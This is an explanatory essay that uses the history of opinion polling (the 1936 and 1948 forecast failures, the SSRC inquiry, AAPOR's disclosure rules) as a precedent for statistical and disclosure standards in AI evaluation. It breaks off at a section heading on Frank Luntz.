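# Opinion Polling as a Precedent for Standards in AI Evaluation

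## What polls and AI evaluations measure

An opinion poll estimates what a population thinks by questioning a small part of it. An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, including the tasks, the set-up in which the system attempts them and the scoring. Each produces a number, usually a percentage, which readers mostly use to judge something the tester never observed. They use the answers of a thousand people to estimate the views of the whole population, and a model's success on a few hundred programming problems to predict how it will do on other ones.

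Pollsters have dealt with this gap for about ninety years, sometimes badly. Famous polls predicted the wrong winner in the US presidential elections of 1936 and 1948. Over the following decades, survey researchers wrote rules on what pollsters must publish, agreed on shared definitions and started a scheme that recognises organisations for openness. They did much of this work through the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for survey research. It dates from 1947, and all its members sign its code of ethics, according to AAPOR's *Who We Are*. People who test AI systems now face a similar problem, and some of them have turned to survey research for help.

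### From a sample to a population

A pollster first decides which population the poll is about, such as all adults in a country. They then find a list that covers nearly everyone in it, draw names at random, contact those people and ask them all the same questions. Survey researchers call this probability sampling. Many cheaper polls skip the random draw and take volunteers from advertisements or from websites that offer rewards.

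Pollsters need to correct the raw answers because some groups respond more readily than others. College graduates, for example, are more likely to take surveys than people without a degree. Pollsters therefore use weighting, which counts each answer from an underrepresented group a little more heavily, until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, race and education. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) reports that the Center typically weights its own polls on 12 traits. Election pollsters must also estimate who will vote, because roughly a third of eligible Americans sit out presidential elections and many people feel social pressure to say that they will vote.

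Only then can the pollster say that 50% of the public holds some view. The margin of error attached to such a figure comes from a short formula:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the fraction of people who give a certain answer, and n is the number of respondents. The formula comes from counting that answer as 1 and every other answer as 0. If a fraction p of the population would give that answer, the variance of one randomly chosen person's answer is p(1−p). Averaging n independent answers divides that variance by n. Its square root is then the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's percentage and the population's. In large samples these distances follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, where 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre.

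With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, so the pollster reports a margin of about plus or minus 3 percentage points. If the pollster drew many samples this way, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the population's true figure.

AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains that pollsters usually quote the margin of error for a result of 50% because it is largest there. Increasing the sample size has diminishing returns, and going from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about one point. The margin is much larger for subgroups, such as 6.9 points for 200 Hispanic respondents in a poll of 1,000 adults. The margin on a candidate's lead is about twice the margin on one candidate's share, since in a two-way race each point one candidate gains comes from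 the other.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula for the margin of error uses only the sample proportion p and the sample size n. It accounts only for error from random sampling, so it assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection, everyone selected answered, and every recorded answer was the person's real opinion. When one of these conditions fails, the margin does not include the resulting error, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

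Suppose that 52% of a population supports a measure, but only 5% of supporters answer the pollster's call, compared with 6% of opponents. The poll will show about 47% support, wrongly indicating that supporters are a minority. With a million respondents, the margin of error would be a tenth of a point, but the poll would still show about 47%. Weighting can correct this if the difference in response follows a trait that the pollster measures. If supporters and opponents of the same age, race and education respond at different rates, weighting on those traits does not remove the error.

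Pew Research Center lists three sources of error besides chance: noncoverage (some people are not on the list the pollster samples from), nonresponse (some do not take part), and measurement error (some misunderstand the question or misreport their views). Citing several studies, the Center estimates that the average total error is close to twice what a typical margin of error implies. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 US general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than the margin-of-error formula allows, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. Some of those misses reflect voters who decided after the poll rather than bad measurement, but the gap is far too large to be explained by chance.

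AAPOR states that a poll's overall margin of error cannot be measured, because nobody can reliably measure the error caused by a badly worded question or a careless interview. The ordinary margin of error covers only chance in drawing the sample, and it applies only to probability samples. Survey researchers use the term "total survey error" for error from all sources, including chance in drawing the sample.

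### The steps of an AI evaluation

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming, shows how an AI evaluation works. Each task is a report of a software fault from a popular project written in Python. The model receives a prompt containing the report and instructions, then attempts a repair. It works through a harness, the tools and control software that let it take actions such as reading files and running commands. Grading is automatic, and a repair passes only if it fixes the tests that failed before and breaks none that worked. The score is the share of tasks that the model passes.

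Other evaluations differ mainly in the grading. If a task calls for an essay or advice, no program can check the answer, so evaluators use human graders or a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. A model may also answer differently each time, so evaluators often run several attempts, or trials, per task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a test of an "agent" is a test of the model and the harness working together. A score from one harness may therefore not carry over to another, somewhat as people may answer a live interviewer differently from a web form.

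The same statistics apply to AI evaluations, but the questions take the place of the respondents, because a pollster asks many people a few questions while an evaluator asks one model many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. For answers marked right or wrong, the margin of error is given by the pollster's formula, with the model's score in place of p and the number of questions in place of n. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 questions, so a model that scores 80% on it has a margin of about 6 points. On MATH, which has 5,000 questions, the same score has a margin of about 1 point. The formula needs adjusting when questions come in groups, because several questions about one passage carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading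 test, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the simple one.

Evaluators do not always want to generalise beyond the questions in a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* found that some pairs of models differed clearly on the exact questions, but there was not enough evidence to tell them apart on the wider set. Reports often give one percentage without specifying which kind of accuracy it estimates.

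Random sampling is also harder in AI evaluation than in polling. A good list can cover most of a country's adults, but nobody has a list of all possible programming problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading research conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. A margin of error on such a test has the same weakness as one on a poll of volunteers. Only 16% of the tests used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. To account for errors beyond the choice of questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts total survey error into "total evaluation error", which splits the uncertainty of a score among items, prompts, judges and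 repeated runs.

### Capability, value and safety evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified is an example, and its tasks have answers that a program can check.

A value evaluation tests the opinions, priorities or political leanings that a model expresses or acts on. An evaluator might take a question from a national survey, such as whether the government should do more to reduce income differences, ask a model several hundred times in varied wordings, and compare the spread of its answers with the public's. There is no answer key to score against, so the result is a description of the model, and its usefulness depends heavily on whether the model would say the same things in ordinary use.

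A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful, or whether its safeguards work. AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Graders decide whether each response is unsafe. Reasonable graders can disagree about this, though they seldom disagree about whether a piece of software runs.

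The categories overlap. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures a capability, but evaluators run it for safety reasons. Whether evaluators want to measure a model's best performance or its typical behaviour matters more in practice. Here, elicitation means trying to draw out the strongest performance a model can give. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the word more broadly, to mean bringing out a model's abilities at whatever level the test's purpose requires, including typical performance. The Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do. Evaluators measuring best performance should therefore adapt the prompt to the model, while those measuring typical behaviour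 have to keep conditions close to real use and avoid prompts tuned for high scores.

### Construct validity

A test can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is said to measure. That quality, such as reasoning ability or harmlessness, is called the "construct", and it cannot be measured directly as a person's height can. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of traits such as personality.

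Polls and AI evaluations can both record something other than what they are meant to measure. A question about whether someone plans to vote is meant to capture future behaviour, but it records what the person tells a stranger. In AI evaluation the problem is often harder to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, so it should not be taken as a measure of general mathematical ability.

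One check is to compare tests with each other. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models, and should track scores on tests of unrelated abilities less closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two patterns, known as convergent and discriminant validity, as the core of construct validity. The check requires some agreement on what is being measured, which is often missing. Among the tests in Bean and colleagues' review that defined their subject, 47.8% used a contested definition. This problem was common in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, and the reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example. Adding questions to such a test would narrow its margin of error but would not resolve the disagreement over the definition.

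### Four remedies

Proposals to make tests more trustworthy often run together disclosure, common definitions, certification and accreditation. They do different jobs.

A disclosure standard specifies what testers must publish about their methods but lets them choose which methods to use. Under AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, member organisations publish details such as who paid for a survey, the exact wording of the questions, how they found the respondents and how they weighted the answers. AAPOR does not judge the quality of the methods, so a pollster can use a poor method, describe it fully and remain a member in good standing. Disclosure helps critics find faults only if someone examines what is published.

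Common definitions make results comparable, though not necessarily correct. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Over three attempts, it will succeed every time in about 42% of cases and at least once in about 98%. Three evaluators could therefore report 42%, 75% and 98% for the same model on the same task, and all call the figure a success rate. Evaluators also differ on what "evaluation" means, with some using it for a single set of tasks and others for the whole testing exercise. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated tests and asked the public which terms the field should standardise (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

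Certification is a finding by an outside body that a person, organisation or product meets a stated standard. It spares the reader from judging the details, but it can be no better than the standard. One body can write the standard and another can certify against it. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, for example, publishes standards but does not issue certificates.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent to test or certify others. The international definition in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* also includes impartiality and consistent operation. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certification body can check a company against it, and UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, has been developing a scheme to accredit those certification bodies. The certificate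 concerns the company's management, so it does not establish that any particular test score is right.

The labels can mislead. Organisations that join AAPOR's scheme sign a "Certification Agreement", and AAPOR reviews two of their reports every two years to "recertify" them. AAPOR is certifying openness about methods, but a newspaper reader who sees the logo could easily take it for a promise of accuracy. None of the four remedies establishes construct validity on its own, either. An accredited body could certify a test that is fully disclosed and properly defines every term but measures something other than what its name suggests. Which of these remedies made polling more trustworthy, and would they do the same for AI evaluation?

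## 1936 to 1949: two failed forecasts and the first inquiry

The inquiry was the first institution to come out of polling's failures. After the major polls picked the wrong winner in 1948, a committee of researchers examined the pollsters' methods and published its findings within two months. A much larger error in 1936 had prompted no inquiry, and textbooks still repeat an explanation of that error that came mostly from rival pollsters.

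### The Literary Digest poll

The *Literary Digest* was a weekly American magazine known for its straw polls, which counted whatever ballots people chose to send in. It had correctly named the winner of the previous five presidential elections (Igo, 2006, *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*). In 1936 it mailed about 10 million postcard ballots, mainly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers. Nearly 2.4 million people replied (Lusinchi, 2012, *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*). The magazine forecast that Alf Landon, the Republican challenger, would beat President Franklin D. Roosevelt by 54% to 41%. Roosevelt won 61% of the vote and finished 24 points ahead, and the *Digest* went out of business two years later.

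The sample was enormous. If those 2.4 million people had been a random sample of voters, the margin of error would have been:

1.96 × √(0.25/2,400,000) ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06 of a percentage point

The *Digest* predicted that Roosevelt would get 42.9% of the votes for the two main candidates, and he got 62.5%. The error was 19.6 points, more than 300 times the margin of error. A random sample of 25 voters has a margin of error of 19.6 points, so it would have come closer than the *Digest* about 95 times in 100. Mailing another 10 million ballots to the same kinds of people would have left the error almost unchanged.

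### The people who did not reply

The usual explanation is that the *Digest* polled the rich. During the Depression, people with cars and telephones were richer than most, and richer people leaned Republican. George Gallup, who had founded a competing poll in 1935, gave this explanation for the rest of his career. He had a business reason to, since he sold a different way of choosing respondents. Igo's history of the early pollsters also gives this explanation for the *Digest*'s failure.

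Lusinchi tested it with data from Gallup's organisation. In May 1937 Don Cahalan, a master's student, had persuaded Gallup's staff to ask people in a national survey how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. The survey also recorded who owned a car or a telephone. It included too many owners and too many Roosevelt voters, so Lusinchi weighted the answers to match the known election result and ownership rates.

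Roosevelt clearly had less support among wealthier voters. After weighting, he had 72.5% of voters with neither a car nor a telephone, about 60% of those with only one of the two, and 46.4% of those with both. But he still won 53.9% of voters who owned at least one, so a poll of only these owners would have predicted the right winner if all of them had responded.

Lusinchi then looked at the 764 people who remembered receiving a *Digest* ballot. Those who returned it favoured Landon, and those who did not favoured Roosevelt by about three to two. If everyone on the mailing list had replied, Roosevelt would have received an estimated 56.6%. This figure divides the total error into two parts:

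- error from the mailing list: 62.5 − 56.6 = 5.9 points
- error from nonresponse: 56.6 − 42.9 = 13.7 points

Nonresponse therefore caused about 70% of the error. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list sent in their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi suggests that many Landon supporters were angry about Roosevelt's New Deal and used the poll to show it.

Weighting the replies by wealth would not have solved this. Among people who owned both a car and a telephone, 34.5% of Landon's supporters replied but only 16.9% of Roosevelt's did. Even if that group had split evenly, its returned ballots would have favoured Landon by about two to one.

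It is uncertain exactly how much of the error came from the list and how much from nonresponse. The 1937 survey was not a random sample, and 64% of those who remembered getting a ballot said they had returned it, though the true rate was 24%. To weight the survey, Lusinchi had to assume that the corrections needed for people who replied also suited those who did not. Peverill Squire, a political scientist who analysed the same survey in 1988 without this weighting, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse.

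Other evidence supports Lusinchi's main conclusion, though. In Chicago and two Pennsylvania cities, the *Digest* had mailed ballots to registered voters, whether or not they had telephones, and the replies still favoured Landon. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Cahalan telephoned a random sample of people from the *Digest*'s own list soon after the election and found that Landon's supporters had been twice as likely as Roosevelt's to return their ballots.

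### Quota sampling

Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley all predicted Roosevelt's victory in 1936 with far fewer respondents than the *Digest*. They called their polls scientific, and by the 1940s their standard method was quota sampling.

To apply this method, Gallup's organisation first estimated how voters divided by state, urban or rural residence, sex, age, income and party preference. It used these proportions to give each interviewer quotas to fill, such as a certain number of older women with low incomes. The interviewers chose whom to question. Many pollsters thought it rude to ask about income, so interviewers estimated it from a person's neighbourhood, clothes and possessions, such as a refrigerator. They often guessed ages too. When the interviewers had filled their quotas, the office added up the answers, and the sample resembled the electorate on every trait in the quotas.

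A quota sample could still differ from the population on any trait the quotas didn't cover. An interviewer who needed five poor respondents could pick the five who seemed friendliest or lived on the safest street. Igo cites research from the 1940s showing that middle-class interviewers avoided the poorest people, which tilted the polls towards Republicans. Since nobody knew each person's chance of being selected, the formula for the margin of error did not apply.

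Pollsters also deliberately underrepresented some groups. Gallup wanted his samples to match the people who would vote, and he assumed that women, Black Americans and the poor would vote less. In 21 of his surveys from 1936 and 1937, women made up 34% of respondents. Black Americans made up 1.9%, though they were about 10% of the population. Many Black Southerners were barred from voting, but the quotas also reflected pollsters' guesses about who cared about politics.

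Gallup's 1936 forecast was not especially accurate, although the election seemed to prove that the new polls worked. He predicted that Roosevelt would win 55.7% of the two-party vote, which was 6.8 points too low. Lusinchi estimates that the *Digest* would have done slightly better than Gallup if everyone on its list had replied. According to one source Lusinchi cites, Gallup's sample was 125,000 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so chance cannot explain the miss.

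Gallup looked right in 1936 because the election was a landslide. With Roosevelt at 62.5%, a pollster could underestimate him by 12 points and still name the winner. Later successes were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Roper's forecast for the 1940 election was closer than Gallup's only because two serious mistakes cancelled out, according to *Polls and Public Opinion*, a November 1948 article in the *New Zealand Listener*. The statistician W. Edwards Deming had warned in 1947 that unless someone could explain why a method like this had worked, they had no objective basis for expecting it to work next time.

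### The 1948 forecasts

In 1948 President Harry Truman, a Democrat, ran against the Republican Thomas Dewey. Gallup wrote that year that an error as large as the *Digest*'s was now "unthinkable" and that even one half as large was highly improbable. The Nation's *Media Misses Mark on Truman's Election* reprinted the passage. Roberts recalls in *The Truman surprise* that Roper was certain of the outcome nearly two months before election day.

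All three pollsters wrongly forecast a Dewey win. The forecasts below come from Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, and the last column is Dewey's share minus Truman's.

| | Dewey | Truman | Others | Dewey's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossley | 50% | 45% | 5% | +5 |
| Gallup | 50% | 44% | 6% | +6 |
| Roper | 53% | 38% | 9% | +15 |
| Result | 45% | 50% | 5% | −5 |

Roper underestimated Truman by 12 points, more than half the *Digest*'s error. Gallup's error, measured as a share of the two-party vote, was a little under 6 points, down from 6.8 in 1936. But Truman won only about 52.6% of that vote, so any pollster who underestimated him by more than 2.6 points would name the wrong winner. People ridiculed Gallup in 1948 even though they had praised him in 1936, when his error was larger. Naming the winner is a poor test of a polling method because it depends on how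 close the election is as well as on how accurate the poll is.

### The Social Science Research Council's inquiry

Americans voted on 2 November. Within days, newspapers reported calls for the pollsters to disclose their technical data, and on 6 November *The New York Times* reported that the three organisations had agreed to release it once they had finished analysing it themselves. No law or professional rule required them to, but they badly needed to regain public trust. Gallup visited 30 newspapers that had cancelled his service, and Roper published a column admitting that he "couldn't have been more wrong", according to WisContext's *The Same River Twice* (2016).

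The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a private organisation that supports such research, appointed an investigating committee eight days after the election. The Carnegie and Rockefeller Foundations paid for the inquiry. The committee included Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist who had directed hundreds of surveys of American soldiers during the Second World War. The SSRC's president had asked for his help within days of the election, according to Jackson Toby's profile of Stouffer (2019).

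The statistician Frederick Mosteller led the technical work. Newspapers carried the committee's findings on 27 December, 55 days after the election. The full report, Mosteller's *The pre-election polls of 1948* (1949), ran to 396 pages. It described working methods that the pollsters had seldom discussed in public, such as how they trained interviewers and which groups they deliberately undersampled. Igo notes that Gallup trained his interviewers by mail and had nobody supervising them in the field. Roper sent the committee ten questions about what might have gone wrong. The first, he told readers in *Roper Lists Possible Defects in Polling*, was whether his interviewers had questioned the wrong people.

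### What went wrong in 1948

The committee identified eight major steps in making a forecast and concluded that errors could occur at every one. Some were clerical, such as mistakes in punching and tabulating the cards that stored the answers. Others were harder to detect, such as the effect of an interviewer's social class on what people were willing to say. Three broad causes received most of the attention in the following months.

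According to Random Services, the generally accepted explanation is that interviewers may have chosen too many Republicans, because quota sampling let them pick people who were easy to find and Republicans were slightly easier to find.

The pollsters also misjudged who would vote. Roper spent six and a half months comparing election returns and found that poorer city voters had become more Democratic and turned out in greater numbers. In Boston's poorest wards, the Republican share fell from 32.2% in 1944 to 17.5% in 1948. Roper pointed out that better sampling would not have solved this problem, since about half the people in any sample of adults do not vote.

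Finally, many voters decided late. Stouffer and his colleague Duncan MacRae wrote a chapter of the report on the evidence for a last-minute swing to Truman, which the pollsters had overlooked. Crossley came to believe that Dewey had probably still been ahead in late October. If so, even a perfect poll taken then would have shown the wrong candidate ahead.

It was much harder to say how much each cause contributed, because an election result shows only a poll's total error. Gallup underestimated Truman by 6 points. Biased selection might have caused 4 of those points and late decisions 2, or the other way round, and the published figures would be the same. To separate the causes, researchers need more data, such as interviews with the same people before and after the election.

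Frederick Stephan, a Princeton statistician who worked on the inquiry, told AAPOR's conference in June 1949 that researchers had found possible errors in every phase of polling but could not tell which had mattered (Bower, 1949, *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research*). The session's chairman doubted that anyone would ever know what had happened.

The investigators were more definite about false confidence. Stouffer and MacRae wrote that polls were good at describing what people currently thought but less reliable for predicting what they would do, and they urged more caution in basing predictions on current opinion. The committee saw no reason to think errors as large as those of 1948 were unlikely to recur. Stephan wanted pollsters to tell the public this plainly, so that nobody would assume they had fixed the problem. Crossley went further than most, arguing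 that the best possible poll in 1948 would only have shown a close race. If a pollster had published the same percentages with an honest account of what could go wrong, the poll would still have shown Dewey ahead, but readers would have had less reason to treat the election as settled.

### The inquiry's own interests

In a 2018 article in *Annals of Science*, Lusinchi argues that the SSRC stepped in partly to protect the reputation of social science. Congress was drafting legislation for a National Science Foundation, and social scientists were losing their fight to be included. At a House hearing in 1946, one witness joked that the country had about 137 million social scientists, roughly its entire population. Many researchers considered the sample survey their most important tool, so their opponents could easily use the failure of the polls against them.

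Survey researchers were also divided, and supporters of probability sampling had criticised quotas for years. Congress had questioned Gallup about his methods in 1944, and Angus Campbell of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center told the 1949 conference that the criticisms made then still applied. Rensis Likert, the Center's director, blamed "outdated methods" in a magazine interview ten days after the 1948 election. Lusinchi argues that the committee kept this dispute from becoming the centre of attention because the SSRC did not want to publicise how divided the field was.

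The committee said it had to act quickly because a long controversy might do unjustified harm to "social science research generally". This motive does not make its findings wrong, and a committee that only wanted to reassure the public would probably not have warned that the same failure could happen again. But it did have a reason to spread the blame across many steps rather than focus on the method most commercial pollsters used, so Stephan's argument that nobody could rank the causes suited the SSRC as well as being statistically sound.

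The Michigan group's own evidence did not settle the dispute. Its survey of 662 people, included in the American National Election Studies' *1948 Time Series Study*, was mostly about foreign policy but also asked about the election. Campbell said it found an even split, with 20% undecided. This was closer to the result than Gallup's forecast, but a random sample of 662 has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and the undecided voters could have gone either way.

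The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) had already suggested that expert statisticians with no connection to the polls could audit them, as accountants audit a company's books. The SSRC's committee was independent of the three pollsters, but several of its members had built their careers on surveys. People without that experience would have been less invested in the outcome, though they would probably have missed more technical faults.

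### What the pollsters changed

At the 1949 conference, the pollsters described what they would do differently. Crossley would keep polling as late as possible, put much more effort into predicting turnout, and make no categorical prediction, even the night before the election. Gallup was designing a national probability sample and had studied when 31,000 people were at home, so that interviewers would waste fewer visits. Roper wondered whether pollsters should forecast elections at all.

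Roper tried probability sampling in New York City that year and soon gave it up. Interviewers had to count homes on selected blocks and question people at fixed intervals. They found locked front doors, buildings without doorbells and doormen who threw them out. In Harlem, many residents were suspicious of white strangers asking who lived where. One interviewer admitted being tempted to choose homes where someone was in. Roper concluded that strict rules would drive interviewers to cheat, so it was better to give them some choice. His decision also saved money, but it meant his polls missed the people who were hardest to reach.

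Clients put little pressure on the pollsters to reform. Gallup lost several corporate contracts, including one with Walt Disney's company, but business for market research firms and opinion polls returned to its 1948 level within six months. Roper wrote in March 1949 that he had lost no clients. Igo argues that the pollsters had known about many of their faults for years and began serious reforms only when a public failure threatened their income. By that reasoning, the quick recovery of business removed much of the pressure to complete those reforms.

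The pollsters did become more cautious in public, but their caution also drew criticism. Just before the 1952 election, Stouffer said that the final Gallup and Roper polls left enough undecided voters for the Democrat, Adlai Stevenson, to win (Lukas, 1952, *Stouffer Says Odds Even on Adlai*). Dwight Eisenhower won easily. Roper, who had refused to make an absolute prediction, complained that newspapers now attacked the pollsters for failing to predict a landslide. Editors wanted forecasts that were both clear and accurate, which a pollster who was honest about the uncertainty could not promise.

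Research on the underlying problems took longer still. Stouffer chaired a joint committee of the SSRC and the National Research Council that commissioned studies of how interviewers influence answers. The work was under way by the 1949 conference, but NORC's report on it, *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect*, is dated August 1953. Michigan's small 1948 survey grew into a continuing series of election studies. The series became a national programme in 1977, with major funding from the National Science Foundation, according to the university's Institute for Social Research.

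The SSRC's committee could examine what had happened, but it had no power to make pollsters change their methods or to check whether they had. Elmo Wilson, AAPOR's president, asked the 1949 conference to consider setting up a permanent review board on standards of opinion research. He insisted that the standards had to come from within the profession and that only the profession could enforce them.

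## 1947 to 2009: a disclosure code, public censures and two other models

Wilson had made a similar proposal two years earlier, when he helped draft AAPOR's constitution. The draft included a board on professional standards, and the argument over it nearly stopped the association from forming. Over the next forty years, AAPOR's members agreed on what researchers must disclose about their work, but not on what counts as good research. They then found they could do little to a pollster who refused to disclose it. France passed a law instead, and an international committee wrote a standard that outside auditors could use to check firms.

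### Did failure produce the rules?

Pollsters were discussing professional standards before their embarrassment in 1948, so the dates mostly do not fit the idea that it led them to adopt rules. AAPOR grew out of a meeting in Central City, Colorado, in July 1946, where Gallup sat on a panel about standards. Its founders set it up on 4 September 1947, 14 months before Truman's victory, but the rules themselves took much longer.

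| Year | What AAPOR did | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Set up a standards committee | Could propose rules but not impose them |
| 1948 | Commended two model codes | None |
| 1960 | Adopted a code of ethics | Applied to members, but said little about disclosure |
| 1967 | Approved a list of facts to publish with a poll | Advice only |
| 1975 | Adopted procedures for handling complaints | Allowed formal inquiries |
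| 1986 | Added minimum disclosure rules to the code | Mandatory |

According to *Developing Nonresponse Standards* (Smith 1999), AAPOR's first attempt at standards ended with the codes commended in 1948. Leaders of commercial polling had prepared them, and one listed about 15 facts that every survey report should include. AAPOR hoped that detailed performance standards would follow, but made no significant progress for a decade. In 1950 the chair of the standards committee said he would not push for rules on good and bad research, because earlier committees had struggled to agree on any.

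Gallup led the effort that produced the 1967 list because political polling was growing quickly and he worried about pollsters who used questionable methods or released only the results that helped a candidate. Weldon (2020), in *Standards and scoring to increase transparency for archived public opinion data*, argues that the threat of regulation also influenced the decision to approve it. In 1943 Senator Gerald Nye had proposed making pollsters disclose their sample sizes and keep their records for two years. In 1968 Representative Lucien Nedzi introduced a tougher bill, with disclosure rules backed by a $1,000 fine, 90 days in jail or both. Neither proposal became law. AAPOR's governing body, the Executive Council, had approved the list a year before Nedzi's bill, so the bill cannot have prompted the decision, but a more general fear of legislation might have. Nedzi later suggested to pollsters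 that the prospect of a law might be as effective as passing one.

The failed forecasts of 1948 may have contributed indirectly to mandatory disclosure. They left politicians and journalists suspicious of polls, which made regulation easier to imagine, and they led three companies to open their records to the SSRC's committee. But AAPOR's code did not make disclosure mandatory until 38 years later, and the pressures of the 1960s explain that change better.

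### Standards of practice and standards of disclosure

A standard of practice is a rule for how researchers do their work, such as a requirement to draw samples at random or to call back a certain number of times when nobody answers. Many of AAPOR's founders wanted such rules, and many others were determined to prevent them.

The minutes of the founding meeting, printed in David (1948), *Second International Conference on Public Opinion Research*, record an argument over the proposed Standards Board. Henry David, one of the constitution's three drafters, explained that the board would try to write down the principles of scientific method in polling and submit them to the members, but would have no power to impose them. Claude Robinson, of the commercial Opinion Research Corporation, still called the plan "authoritarian" because it would let a few people assume authority over everyone else.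 He thought that standards should emerge from free debate. Another member pointed out that the American Marketing Association's standards committee had never agreed. Two more said that the principles the board was meant to write down were still largely unknown.

When someone moved to delete the board, John Riley replied that voting against the board would amount to voting against the whole association. Wilson warned that critics of polling would react badly if the constitution ignored standards. The motion failed, but the members replaced the elected board with a committee. They would elect its chair, and the Executive Council would appoint the other six members.

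Much of this quarrel was about sampling. Academics and government statisticians tended to favour probability samples, while commercial firms used quotas, so any rule on how to choose respondents would have favoured one method over the other. Requiring probability samples would have put Gallup, Roper and Crossley in breach of their own association's standards. A rule that followed common practice would have endorsed quota sampling about a year before the 1948 election exposed its weaknesses.

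A disclosure rule avoided this choice, because supporters of either method could describe how they had found their respondents. The rule would also still make sense when methods changed. There was a respectable scientific argument for it too. In a 1992 account quoted in *Special Topic Session (STS)*, Sidney Hollander wrote that researchers should describe what they did so that others could evaluate their findings objectively. Most members preferred a disclosure rule to detailed technical standards.

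The 1960 code had no performance standards. It asked members to describe their methods "in appropriate detail", which left each researcher to decide what was appropriate. The 1986 rules were much more specific and required researchers to release facts such as the question wording, the interview dates, the population studied and the completion rate (a measure of how many of the chosen people took part).

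The argument over practice returned around 2001, when more firms began to poll volunteers recruited online. According to *A Meeting Place and More* (2020), a history of AAPOR that Smith edited, the Executive Council debated whether a survey without a random sample could be scientific. Some feared that rejecting such surveys would drive away the members who ran them, and others feared that accepting them would damage the whole industry's reputation. The Council eventually decided that a method should be judged by its fitness for a particular purpose, which again avoided a general ruling on what makes a survey good.

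### Why AAPOR does not certify competence

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) forbids members to cite their membership or adherence to the code as evidence of professional competence. The stated reason is that AAPOR does not certify the competence of any person or organisation, but the code does not explain why AAPOR doesn't.

AAPOR probably did not certify pollsters as competent because that would have required an agreed description of competent polling, which its members have disagreed about since their first meeting. In 1947 they would have had to decide whether a pollster who used quotas could be competent, and in 2001 whether one who used online volunteers could be. A rejected pollster might also have sued. AAPOR incorporated in 1964 largely to protect individual members from lawsuits over standards cases.

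Only individuals can join AAPOR (AAPOR, 2019), so a polling company cannot claim to be a member. This helps prevent companies from using the association's name as a seal of approval. It also weakens the code, because a company usually decides what to publish about its polls, and an employee who promised to disclose may not be able to overrule it.

### How well pollsters complied

Disclosure was still not routine after it became mandatory. In 1998 the columnist Arianna Huffington asked polling organisations for the response rates of their latest national polls. She named six in her column. Two refused because the figures were proprietary, and only one supplied any rates, though not for its latest poll. Her account was selective, because she left out the National Opinion Research Center, which had sent her what she asked for. But people from all six organisations belonged to AAPOR, whose code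 had for 12 years required the disclosure of completion rates. Peter Miller, a survey researcher who later became AAPOR's president, called the refusals a straightforward violation.

Newspapers made the problem worse. Welch (2002) examined how eight newspapers covered presidential polls during the 2000 campaign and found that almost every article left out important information. The papers described their own polls better than other people's, but the large national papers did no better than the local ones. Even if a pollster released everything the code required, readers could see very little of it.

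Compliance was still poor a decade later. Henning's *On trust, truth and transparency* cites a Marist Institute study which found that just 9% of the pollsters reporting on the 2012 presidential election disclosed every item on AAPOR's list. This is a demanding measure, since a pollster who left out one minor detail would fail it, but it shows that full disclosure was not normal even after 26 years of mandatory disclosure.

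AAPOR mostly relied on complaints to find violations. Over several decades, its standards committee typically investigated three or four complaints a year, many of which turned out not to involve violations. AAPOR made the procedure complex and legalistic to protect the accused. Members of the Executive Council sometimes asked whether the effort would be better spent on education. Smith's history lists three notable cases since the association's fiftieth anniversary in 1997 that ended in public censure, none of them involving an AAPOR member as the person censured.

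### Frank Luntz, 1997

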